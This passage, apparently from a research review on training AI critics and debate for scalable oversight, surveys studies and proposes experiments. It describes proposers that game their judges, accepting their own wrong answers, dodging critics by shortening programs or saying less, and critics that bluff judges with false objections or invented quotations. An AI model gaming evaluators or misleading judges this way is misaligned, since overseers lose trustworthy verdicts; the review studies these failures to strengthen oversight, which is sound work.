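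Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested larger judges and juries against a proposer trained without a critic. The proposer, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, answered school mathematics questions in a format that left it little room to reason, and learned from its own verdicts on them. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge not used in the training accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% after.

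A jury of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models did not prevent the hacking. Even when all three had to agree before accepting an answer, they accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. The models tended to accept the same wrong answers. Training the proposer against the jury's verdict did not prevent the hacking either.

Requiring a jury to be unanimous to accept an answer would be the wrong choice against a misleading critic, since the critic would need to sway only one judge. Suppose the critic can make each of three judges reject a right answer 30% of the time. If the judges err independently, a unanimous jury rejects the right answer 66% of the time and a majority jury rejects it 22% of the time. If the same bluffs fool all three judges, both juries reject it 30% of the time, the same as a single judge. Zhou's results suggest that judges' errors do overlap, but the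 experiment had no critic, so how much a majority vote would help against one remains untested.

Zhou had much more success by making the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposer's, which cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. A judge that had already worked out the right answer would also be harder for a critic to sway.

This remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem. Zhou shows that a judge that solves each problem independently and accepts only matching answers can accept a wrong answer only when its own answer is wrong, which happened on about 7% of problems in this experiment. Kenton and colleagues' judge failed to solve a third of its problems. Under the same rule, it would reject right answers to those problems even without a critic, because it could not reach them itself. The remedy is therefore least useful for the questions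 debate is meant to handle, which the judge cannot answer alone.

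## Trained critics whose objections can be checked

A false objection helps a critic only if the judge accepts it. Suppose something outside the debate checks every objection and throws out the false ones. No right answer is then rejected, and with *a* as proposer accuracy, the critic's average reward shrinks to

$$(1-a)\,\rho_{\text{wrong}}.$$

The critic gets no reward for bluffing, so it can increase its reward only by exposing more wrong answers. If a trained critic does better than a frozen one under these rules, it must be because it has adapted to the proposer, not because it has learned to mislead the judge.

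### A critic that names a failing test

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a game of this kind in *RLAC* (reinforcement learning with adversarial critic), first released in November 2025. In the programming version, the critic reads the proposer's program and names one input on which it expects the program to fail. A validator runs a reference solution on that input to get the correct output, then runs the proposer's program. If the outputs differ, the critic earns 1 and the proposer 0, and if they match, the rewards are reversed.

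In the earlier task of finding the second-largest distinct value, the reference solution is `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`. The critic wins against the faulty `sorted(xs)[-2]` with the input [3, 5, 5], because the reference returns 3 and the faulty solution returns 5. An empty list doesn't count as a successful objection, because the reference crashes on it too and the validator discards the test.

The prompt forbids the critic from stating the correct output, which rules out miscalculations like the one in Arcadia Alignment's random-walk problem and means that only the critic's choice of input matters.

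In a second task, the proposer writes short biographies and the critic flags one claim as false, along with the sentence that contains it. The validator first confirms that the sentence contains the claim, then checks the claim against Wikipedia. The first step blocks invented quotations, which Kenton and colleagues' critic used against their weakened judge.

Both models train with DPO. The proposer learns to prefer answers that survived the critic's challenge, and the critic learns to prefer challenges that succeeded. In one programming task, a function had to resize a drawing canvas and fill any new area with blank pixels. The proposer's program returned a blank canvas, erasing the drawing. Before training, the critic tested an empty canvas, where there was no drawing to lose. After training, it tested enlarging a filled 2 × 2 canvas to 3 × 3, which exposes the fault.

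The validator can still make mistakes. The training problems came without reference solutions, so Wu and colleagues had a language model write them and kept those that passed the tests supplied with each problem. If a reference solution is wrong on some unusual input, the critic can use that input to defeat a correct program. The references' 99.7% pass rate was measured on the supplied tests, not on the unusual inputs that a trained critic looks for.

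### A gap of two problems

Wu and colleagues tested whether the critic needs to adapt by freezing it and training only the proposer. They measured Pass@1, the share of problems solved at the first attempt, on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The proposer started at 91.5% and reached 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one.

The share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The frozen critic's tests became minor variations of earlier ones. Wu and colleagues report that the proposer learned to avoid detection by simplifying or shortening its programs instead of fixing the bugs.

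The detection rate also falls when the proposer makes fewer mistakes, so a fall doesn't prove evasion. If 60% of programs are faulty and the critic exposes 70% of those, its detection rate is 42%. If only 48% are faulty, the same critic's rate is 34%. The trained critic's rate held steady even though its proposer improved at least as much, so the critic probably became better at finding the faults that remained.

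The difference in accuracy is much weaker evidence. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the three scores correspond to 150, 151 and 153 solved. The 1.2-point gap between the frozen and trained critics is two problems, and Wu and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs for this comparison. Even if the proposer with the trained critic solved every problem the other did plus two more, chance alone would put both differences on the same side half of the time.

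Another experiment by Wu and colleagues shows how easily the HumanEval score changes. When GPT-4o wrote the reference solutions, training with an adapting critic reached 92.1%, the same as with a frozen critic, while the average over nine benchmark scores only went from 56.6 to 56.5. That average would have been a better basis for comparing the two critics, but they do not report it for the frozen one. Their code experiment is some evidence that a frozen critic becomes less effective against the proposer, but almost no evidence that the resulting programs are worse.

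In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He (2026) report a larger gap on code. Their critic predicts whether each program will pass its tests, and its predictions adjust the proposer's reward only to the extent that they agree with the actual test results. Training both models together gave an average score of 48.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 46.2 when they trained the critic first and then the proposer. They repeated their main comparison with three random seeds but give no error bars for this one. The scores also include retries guided by the critic at test time, so they do not measure the proposer alone.

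### Fewer errors or fewer facts

We can learn more about freezing the critic from the biographies. The figures below are averages per eight-sentence biography, with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as proposer. For the last row, Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones.

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
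| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |
| Random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |

The frozen critic did as well as the trained one by share of correct facts. Three runs with a trained critic averaged 0.831 with a standard deviation of 0.016, so a difference of 0.008 is within the normal variation between runs. But the frozen critic's proposer wrote almost four fewer correct facts, a number that varied by only about 0.3 between those three runs. Wu and colleagues conclude that this proposer raised its score by saying less.

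The rules of the game do not obviously explain why a trained critic should prevent this. Whether or not the critic is trained, the proposer loses when the critic finds a false claim and gains nothing for adding a true one. A better critic should, if anything, make a short and cautious biography more attractive to the proposer. The result may be real, but Wu and colleagues offer no mechanism, and they report only one result for the frozen critic.

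The large gain from RLAC's frozen critic matters for debate, where Kenton and colleagues found that frozen critics did no better than having no critic. One likely reason is that a weak critic in RLAC can only miss errors, because the validator correctly judges whatever it is shown. In a debate, the judge may also accept a bad answer for reasons the critic never mentions, or reject a good answer. RLAC depends heavily on a reliable validator, since the proposer learned essentially nothing when the verdicts were random. But RLAC relies on Wikipedia or a reference solution, and debate is meant for questions where neither exists.

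### Useful advice and accurate verdicts

A critic can also help the proposer revise its answer. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows why rewarding the critic when the revised answer is correct doesn't work well on mathematics problems with known solutions. In this setup, a proposer that isn't being trained answers a question, the critic says whether the answer is correct and suggests corrections, and the proposer tries again.

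They tested three rewards based on the revision:

- The first pays 1 if the revised answer is right.
- The second subtracts 1 from that if the original answer was already right. For any given answer this only shifts the reward by a constant, since the critique cannot change the original.
- The third pays 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and nothing otherwise.

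The first two rewards made the critic too cautious, so the proposer mostly kept its answers. The third made it too aggressive. The critic got more wrong answers corrected but did little to stop the proposer from changing right answers to wrong ones. Each reward made the critic better at recognizing either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at the other.

An invented example shows how such a reward can distort the critic's verdicts. Suppose the critic thinks an answer is right with probability *p*. If it calls the answer right, the proposer keeps it. If it calls the answer wrong, the proposer repairs a wrong answer 20% of the time and spoils a right one 30% of the time. Under the first reward, calling the answer wrong pays when

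$$0.2\,(1-p) > 0.3\,p,\quad\text{that is, when } p<40\%.$$

Under the third reward, a spoiled answer costs only 0.2, so the condition becomes

$$0.2\,(1-p) > 0.2\times 0.3\,p,\quad\text{that is, when } p<77\%.$$

An accurate critic would endorse answers it believes are more than 50% likely to be right and reject the rest. The first reward teaches it to endorse some answers it believes are probably wrong, and the third teaches it to reject some it believes are probably right.

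Xi and colleagues therefore train the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic gets a reward of 1 when its verdict on the original answer is correct, and its advice doesn't affect the reward. In the second, they add the reward for a correct revision, keep the reward for accurate verdicts, and penalize the critic for moving too far from the first-stage model. These are the results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH.

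| Critic | Accuracy after revision | Accuracy of the critic's verdicts |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 36.9% | — |
| Fine-tuned on example critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Best earlier method rewarding revisions only | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

The critic trained only to imitate examples provided 7.3 of the 11.7 points gained. Reinforcement learning added the rest, and it improved the critic's verdicts more than the final answers.

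This is relevant to debate because Kenton and colleagues' critic also learned to classify solutions more readily than to bring the judge to the right verdict. But unlike an ordinary debate, where a false objection can earn a reward, Critique-RL denies the critic its reward when a false objection makes a right answer wrong.

Copying the two-stage method would also require known answers. A developer could train the critic on checkable problems and hope that its accuracy carries over to problems that can't be checked. Xi and colleagues tried something similar with TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions outside the training data. With a stronger reasoning model as proposer, their critic's verdicts were right 51% of the time, compared with 24% for the critic that had only imitated examples. But the trained critic still endorsed far too many wrong answers. Only 22% of the proposer's original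 answers were right, so a critic that rejected everything would have scored 78%.

### Writing tasks with no answer to check

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, August 2026) compares frozen and updated critics on creative writing and research reports. These tasks have no outside check, so a large language model, gpt-oss-120B, supplies the critic's reward. It reads the original response, the critique and the revision, and scores whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the proposer followed the critique and whether that aspect of the response improved. DPO then trains the proposer to prefer revisions that gpt-oss-120B rates above the originals.

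The proposer and the trained critics were all based on Qwen3-8B. On WritingBench, a test of writing quality scored out of 100, the proposer reached these scores after training:

| Source of the critiques | Score |
|---|---:|
| No training | 72.33 |
| Prompted gpt-oss-120B | 75.41 |
| Critic trained once, then frozen | 75.96 |
| Critic updated alongside the proposer | 76.72 |

The prompted critic produced 70% of the largest gain. Training a much smaller critic added about half a point, and updating that critic instead of keeping it frozen added another three quarters of a point. The difference was clearer to human readers, who preferred the proposer trained with the updated critic on 36 of 50 prompts and the one trained with the frozen critic on 5. Eight prompts were ties, and one had no majority.

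This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating the critic. In the updated condition, Kim and colleagues trained the proposer in three rounds, each using fresh responses from its latest version. In the other conditions, they trained it once on the same total number of examples. The fresh responses could have helped even with a frozen critic. The scores' standard deviations of about 0.1 come from generating three sets of responses with one trained model, so they do not measure how much scores would vary between training runs. The study also lacks a prompted Qwen3-8B critic, which would have shown what training adds to the same model.

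We also can't rule out that the critic learned to please its judge, gpt-oss-120B. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with that judge on a top-scoring critique and revision for 89.5% of prompts, but Kim and colleagues ran this check with Qwen3-8B as the critic, not with their trained critics. Liu and colleagues' deceptive refusals had already fooled the same judge. However, Kim and colleagues' critic has less incentive to mislead because it is rewarded for helping the proposer, not for defeating it.

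Kim and colleagues also found that when they replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with one four times larger, the critiques received higher ratings, but a Qwen3-8B proposer followed them less closely. For a martial-arts story, the smaller critic asked for a rival character and a stronger mentor, and the proposer added both. The larger critic asked for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the climax and the ending, and the proposer made only scattered changes. A debate judge may similarly get more from one simple counterexample than from a thorough critique it cannot understand.

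### Critics for human reviewers

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared trained and prompted critics at OpenAI. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and then rate critiques of those programs. They trained a reward model on the ratings and used it to train a critic called CriticGPT. Because the contractors knew which bug they had planted, they could easily tell when a critique missed it, but they had no such help in deciding whether the other bugs a critique listed were real.

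Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to prompted ChatGPT's in 62.7% of comparisons on programs with naturally occurring bugs. CriticGPT also invented fewer bugs and raised fewer trivial complaints. But critiques that listed more problems included both more real bugs and more invented ones. Reinforcement learning alone made the critic more precise, but that critic sometimes missed more bugs than prompted ChatGPT did.

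To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques and selected the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score}+\lambda\times\text{number of passages criticized}.$$

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also include more invented ones. CriticGPT's developers did not know which balance would produce the best training data. In a debate, the best balance would depend on whether the judge can dismiss invented bugs, as the contractors often did when they edited CriticGPT's comments. A judge who can't could reject a correct program.

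McAleese and colleagues separately tested whether critiques lead a judge to the right verdict, which contractors' ratings of the critiques do not measure. They used pairs of solutions to hard competition problems, in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve their choices.

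McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was outmatched. They had to sample many solutions to find suitable pairs, but they generated only one critique of each solution, and the critic could not find the remaining bugs. They did little to test whether giving the critic more computation would have helped. This experiment is the closest of these to debate, because the critic had to help a judge who could not check the answer, and it is the only one in which a trained critic gave no clear benefit.

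## Experiments that would tell the regimes apart

Two results about prompted critics seem to conflict. A prompted critic provided most of the gain when Arcadia Alignment selected answers by sampling. Kenton and colleagues instead trained a proposer against critics that did not learn, and found no gain over having no critic. The disagreement could come from the training, which only the second experiment involved, or from differences in the critic, the judge, the tasks or the number of critiques used for each score.

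### Explanations and their tests

| Possible explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training puts more pressure on the proposer | Train against the critic from the sampling experiment and measure accuracy from the first updates | Accuracy first rises above the no-critic run, then falls |
| A single critique makes a noisy reward | Average several critiques per answer during training | The frozen critic starts to help |
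| The proposer learns tricks that work on any question | Train on one set of questions and test on another | Wrong answers get past the critic more often on both sets |
| The sampled critics could not reason privately | Repeat the sampling with private reasoning | Selecting the harshest critique starts to help |
| The frozen critic was weak or conceded too often | Freeze a copy of the starting proposer and try prompts that allow or forbid conceding | The frozen critic helps under at least one prompt |
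| The sampled questions left little room for improvement | Use the same questions for both methods, grouped by difficulty | The methods agree on questions of equal difficulty |
| The judges differ | Repeat both experiments with each judge | The result depends on the judge and not on the method |

The most natural explanation is optimization pressure. The sampling experiment stopped at best-of-20, or about 2 nats of KL divergence, and according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, PPO, a common training algorithm, reaches a much higher KL than best-of-N. Arcadia Alignment acknowledge that their method may "run out of steam". They expect the slope of accuracy against win rate to carry over to training better than the final accuracy does, though they say this is less clear with two players.

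Two recent studies show that a frozen critic can fail quickly or last, though their critics are networks that give a model's work a numerical score, so there is no judge to persuade. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) reports that on Game24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, the model exploited the frozen critic within a few hundred updates. A better frozen critic did not prevent this. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a frozen critic's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones showed no significant trend over 310 training steps. Yet when the researchers used its raw score as the reward, the model first did better on a mathematics exam than one trained with full supervision (29.2 against 25.0), then got worse as it exploited the score's bias towards certain lengths.

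However, if pressure were the only cause, a frozen critic should help at first. If Kenton and colleagues' frozen runs never rose above the baseline, something else must have weakened the critic from the start. Noise is a good candidate, because Arcadia Alignment averaged the judge's score over 50 critiques of each answer, while in a training run the judge normally sees only one. A critic that often conceded would have had a similar effect.

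Private reasoning alone cannot explain the conflict. Arcadia Alignment switched it off, which should have made their prompted critic worse, but theirs is the prompted critic that worked. Private reasoning might still explain why selecting harsher critiques added so little.

A mismatch between critic and proposer could have reduced the benefit too. Kim and colleagues trained three critics from the same starting model, each to help a different proposer, and then used each critic to train Qwen3-8B for writing. Qwen3-8B scored 75.96 with the critic trained to help it, 75.08 with the one for a smaller Qwen model and 74.62 with the one for a small Llama model. All three scores were above the untrained score of 72.33, so a mismatch seems unlikely to have removed the whole benefit.

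The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that a prompted critic helps when the judge's score averages over many critiques and the proposer has not changed much, and that training changed both conditions. Kenton and colleagues could test part of this without a new experiment by publishing the learning curves of their frozen runs.

### The central experiment

To separate these effects, researchers would train proposers under six conditions that differ only in the critic.

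| Condition | What the critic does | What the condition adds to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Baseline |
| Prompted | Writes one critique per answer, with fixed weights | The value of having any critic |
| Averaged | Writes *m* critiques, and the judge's scores are averaged | The value of a less noisy reward |
| Best of *m* | Writes *m* critiques, and only the most damaging counts | The value of harsher criticism, compared with averaging |
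| Trained, then frozen | Learns against the starting proposer, then stops | The value of greater skill |
| Co-trained | Learns throughout | The value of keeping up with the proposer |

The proposer's learning rate and batch size should be the same in every condition. The proposer and critic also need separate weights, so that the co-trained proposer gets no extra practice at finding errors. To measure the benefit of that practice, researchers could add a run in which the proposer also learns to write critiques, while a frozen critic writes the ones the judge reads.

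Averaging need not cost more judging. Kenton and colleagues have the judge vote eight times after one critique. The judge could instead vote once after each of eight critiques. Let *V*<sub>c</sub> be the variance in the judge's acceptance probability from one critique to another, and *V*<sub>v</sub> the average variance of a single vote after a given critique. The variance of the reward for one answer is then

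$$V_c+\frac{V_v}{8}\quad\text{with one critique,}\qquad \frac{V_c+V_v}{8}\quad\text{with eight.}$$

Suppose the judge accepts an answer with probability 0.8 after 70% of critiques and 0.3 after the rest. Using one vote on each of eight critiques, instead of eight votes on one critique, lowers the standard deviation of the reward from 0.27 to 0.17 and only requires writing and reading seven more critiques. The best-of-*m* condition needs more votes per critique, since with a single vote each, the selection would depend mostly on luck. Researchers should also score the chosen critique with fresh votes, because the votes that selected it make it look more damaging than it is.

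Training steps are a poor measure of pressure here, because a step moves the proposer by different amounts under different conditions. KL divergence measures the movement directly:

$$\text{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid q)}{\pi_0(a\mid q)}\right].$$

This measures how much more likely the trained proposer π is than the starting proposer π₀ to write an answer *a* to question *q*, averaged over the answers π writes. If the proposer reasons privately, *a* should include that reasoning in every condition. Researchers could save each proposer at 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 nats and compare the conditions at each point. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses KL to describe both sampling and training, so the sampling results can go on the same plot as the training results.

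But equal KL does not mean equal exploitation. A proposer's KL can rise by several nats from a change in writing style that affects nothing else, and Gao and colleagues found that training produces less optimization per nat than sampling does. Every saved proposer's win rate against the original prompted critic, whichever critic it trained with, would be a useful second scale.

At each point, the researchers would report proposer accuracy and judge accuracy, splitting the judge's errors into wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected. Each entry in the next table compares the co-trained critic with the prompted one. The "peak" is the point where the proposer trained against the prompted critic is most accurate.

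| Measurement | Saturation | Threshold | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer accuracy before the peak | Same | Same | Same or lower |
| Proposer accuracy after the peak | Same | Higher | Lower |
| Wrong answers accepted after the peak | Same | Fewer | Same or slightly fewer |
| Right answers rejected | Same | Same | More |
| Counterexamples that turn out to be real | Same | More after the peak | Same or fewer |
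| Training the critic only from the peak onwards | No effect | Accuracy holds or recovers | Accuracy falls faster |

A real experiment could produce a mixture, such as higher proposer accuracy together with more rejections of right answers.

The other conditions would show why a trained critic helps. If averaging prompted critiques does as well as co-training, the benefit came from a steadier reward, which takes less compute to get without training. If the trained-then-frozen critic matches the co-trained one at first and falls behind later, the critic needs to keep adapting.

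Nobody seems to have run this comparison for debate. Carro and colleagues' October 2026 survey of related work lists three projects that used debate to train models. Of the three, only Kenton and colleagues' study tried a frozen critic. Arcadia Alignment plan to compare their sampling method with full training runs. Kim and colleagues' study of writing comes closest, but no judge in it had to decide whether an answer was right.

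### Putting the same answers before different critics

Proposer accuracy measures whether training the critic improved the proposer. To measure whether it improved the judge's verdicts, researchers need to show the trained and prompted critics the same answers.

For example, suppose the judge catches 90% of plainly wrong answers and 20% of deceptive ones, whichever critic it reads. Half of the wrong answers from a proposer trained against the prompted critic are deceptive, compared with a tenth of those from a proposer co-trained with its critic. The judge then catches 55% of wrong answers in the first run and 83% in the second. Someone comparing the two runs would credit the co-trained critic with a gain of 28 percentage points, although the two critics are equally useful to the judge on any given answer. Scoring right and wrong answers separately does not fix this, because the mix of wrong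 answers differs between the runs.

One experiment uses saved answers from the proposer trained against the prompted critic, some from before the proposer's accuracy peaked and some from after. The trained and prompted critics each criticise every answer, and the same judge rules on each exchange. Let *G* be judge accuracy with the trained critic minus judge accuracy with the prompted one. Under saturation, *G* should be about zero on both sets of answers. In the threshold regime, it should be about zero on the early answers and positive on the late ones. A negative *G* indicates harm, especially if the judge rejects more right answers with the trained critic.

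A critic from the co-trained run learned against a different proposer and may never have encountered the tricks in the saved answers, so it could fail on them even if it was useful in its own run. The researchers should therefore train a third critic against the late proposer, with the proposer's weights fixed, and test it on questions that neither model has seen. If this critic does no better than the prompted one, either the late answers contain few faults that the judge would recognize or the critic has failed to learn to find them.

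Parts of this test already exist. *Unlocking the Critic* applied its frozen critic to answers saved throughout training and showed that the critic's ranking ability had not declined. Researchers could also extend Kenton and colleagues' cross-play to pairings from more distant points in training.

In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues had Qwen3-8B revise a fixed set of answers using critiques from two critics. Its revisions scored 73.82 with the prompted 120-billion-parameter critic and 75.11 with the trained 8-billion-parameter one, a difference of 1.29 points. When they trained proposers on revisions guided by each critic, the proposers' scores differed by only 0.55 points, possibly because they trained only on revisions that a judge preferred to the original response, which would have removed many of the weaker critic's failures. A critic's lead on fixed answers may therefore overstate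 what it adds to training, so both tests are needed.

### Separating skill from persuasion

If the trained critic makes the proposer lose more often, it may have become better at finding faults or better at swaying this judge. In programming, researchers can check by extracting the input the critic names, confirming that the task allows it, and comparing the output of the proposer's program with a trusted solution's. They should record separately whether the program fails on the input and whether the critic stated the correct output, since a critic can get one right without the other. In mathematics, a program can often check a claimed value, and in grid puzzles, it can test the critic's proposed rule against the worked examples.

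A second check is to show the same debates to a judge that played no part in training. If the trained critic's advantage disappears, the critic had probably learned the training judge's habits. A remaining advantage is weaker evidence that it hadn't, because judges tend to miss the same things. A human judge would be a better check than another model from the same family.

Researchers who use several new AI judges should have them vote separately. Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges that discussed their verdicts. In panels of similar judges, correct minorities abandoned their answer more often than incorrect minorities corrected theirs, even though the correct minorities had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, but none of the group methods significantly improved AI judges' accuracy. Human groups' accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3% under weighted voting.

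The most direct sign of harm is a rise in successful objections to right answers. To measure it, researchers would give both critics answers known to be right, then count how often each critic invents a fault and how often the judge believes it. If the prompt forbids the critic to concede, as Arcadia Alignment's does, the critic objects every time, so only the second count is informative. In Elasky and colleagues' debates between prompted models, the judge wrongly rejected a right answer in 0% to 7.5% of all cases, which gives a rough baseline. Detecting a rise in wrongful rejections from 4% to 8% of right answers would take about 550 right answers per critic if the critics saw different answers, and usually fewer if they saw the same ones.

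Researchers could also swap critiques between answers. Kim and colleagues did this for writing. A second draft raised the score by 2.78 points with the right critique, 0.55 with a critique of some other response, and 0.97 with no critique, so the content of the critique mattered. In a debate, researchers could attach a critique of one wrong answer to a different answer to the same question. If the judge still rejects the answer about as often, it is probably responding to the presence or tone of an objection rather than its content.

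### Starting the critic's training late

If training the critic helps only after the proposer has learned to exploit the prompted critic, a developer could save money by waiting until then to train it. To test this, researchers would split the proposer's run against the prompted critic into two branches when judge accuracy peaks. One branch would keep the prompted critic, and the other would start training it. A third run, with the critic trained from the start, would show whether starting late makes the judge less accurate.

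The late critic might fail even in the threshold regime, because it may have nothing to learn from. Suppose the model writes four critiques of each answer and the judge votes eight times after each critique. If each vote has a 10% chance of going against the proposer, at least one of the 32 votes will do so on 97% of answers. If that chance has fallen to 1%, this happens on only 28% of answers, and on the other 72% every critique earns zero reward. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with starting points before and well after the peak, and record how often critiques of the same answer earn different rewards.

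A developer without true answers also cannot see the peak, and so cannot easily tell when to start. The experiment should look for a warning sign that doesn't require true answers, such as the training judge accepting more answers while a separate judge accepts fewer. Where true answers are available, the critic's performance could also determine when to train it further. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* gives its critic extra training whenever its AUC on recent work falls below 0.9.

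### How many questions and runs

Arcadia Alignment's comparison on programming used ten questions, too few to reveal a modest gain. For each question, take proposer accuracy with the optimized critic minus accuracy with the prompted one. If these differences have a standard deviation of σ points across questions, the number of questions needed to detect an average gain of δ points is about

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

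The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. With σ = 20 and δ = 3, this comes to about 350 questions. Arcadia Alignment do not report σ, so the σ values in the table are assumptions. The costs are based on their figure of about $500 per question.

| Assumed σ | Questions needed to detect a 3-point gain | Cost | Smallest gain that 10 questions would reliably reveal |
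|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 points | 88 | $44,000 | 9 points |
| **20 points** | **350** | **$175,000** | **18 points** |
| 30 points | 785 | $390,000 | 27 points |

The figures in the last column are slightly too low because researchers also have to estimate σ from the data. With only ten questions, this raises the 18 points to about 20.

Most of the cost comes from rebuttals, which account for 50,000 of the 52,550 texts the debater writes per question. If cost is proportional to the number of texts, leaving out the rebuttals would reduce it to about $24 per question, or roughly $8,500 for 350 questions. But optimizing the critic looked helpful on average only in programming with rebuttals. A sensible compromise is to write fewer rebuttals to each critique and spend the savings on more questions.

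Establishing saturation also requires a large sample, because a small experiment will usually show no significant difference between two critics even if one is better. With 350 questions and σ = 20, the 95% interval extends about 2 points either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would rule out gains much above 2 points. With ten questions, gains of up to 14 points would still be possible.

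Comparing training conditions takes several runs of each as well as enough questions, because two runs with the same settings can end at different accuracies. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point (also an assumption), detecting a 2-point difference between two conditions takes five or six runs of each, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 17. Running all six conditions at that scale would take a lot of compute, so a first study could compare no critic, a prompted critic and a co-trained critic, with five or six runs of each. The other three conditions would be worth running once the prompted and co-trained curves had separated.
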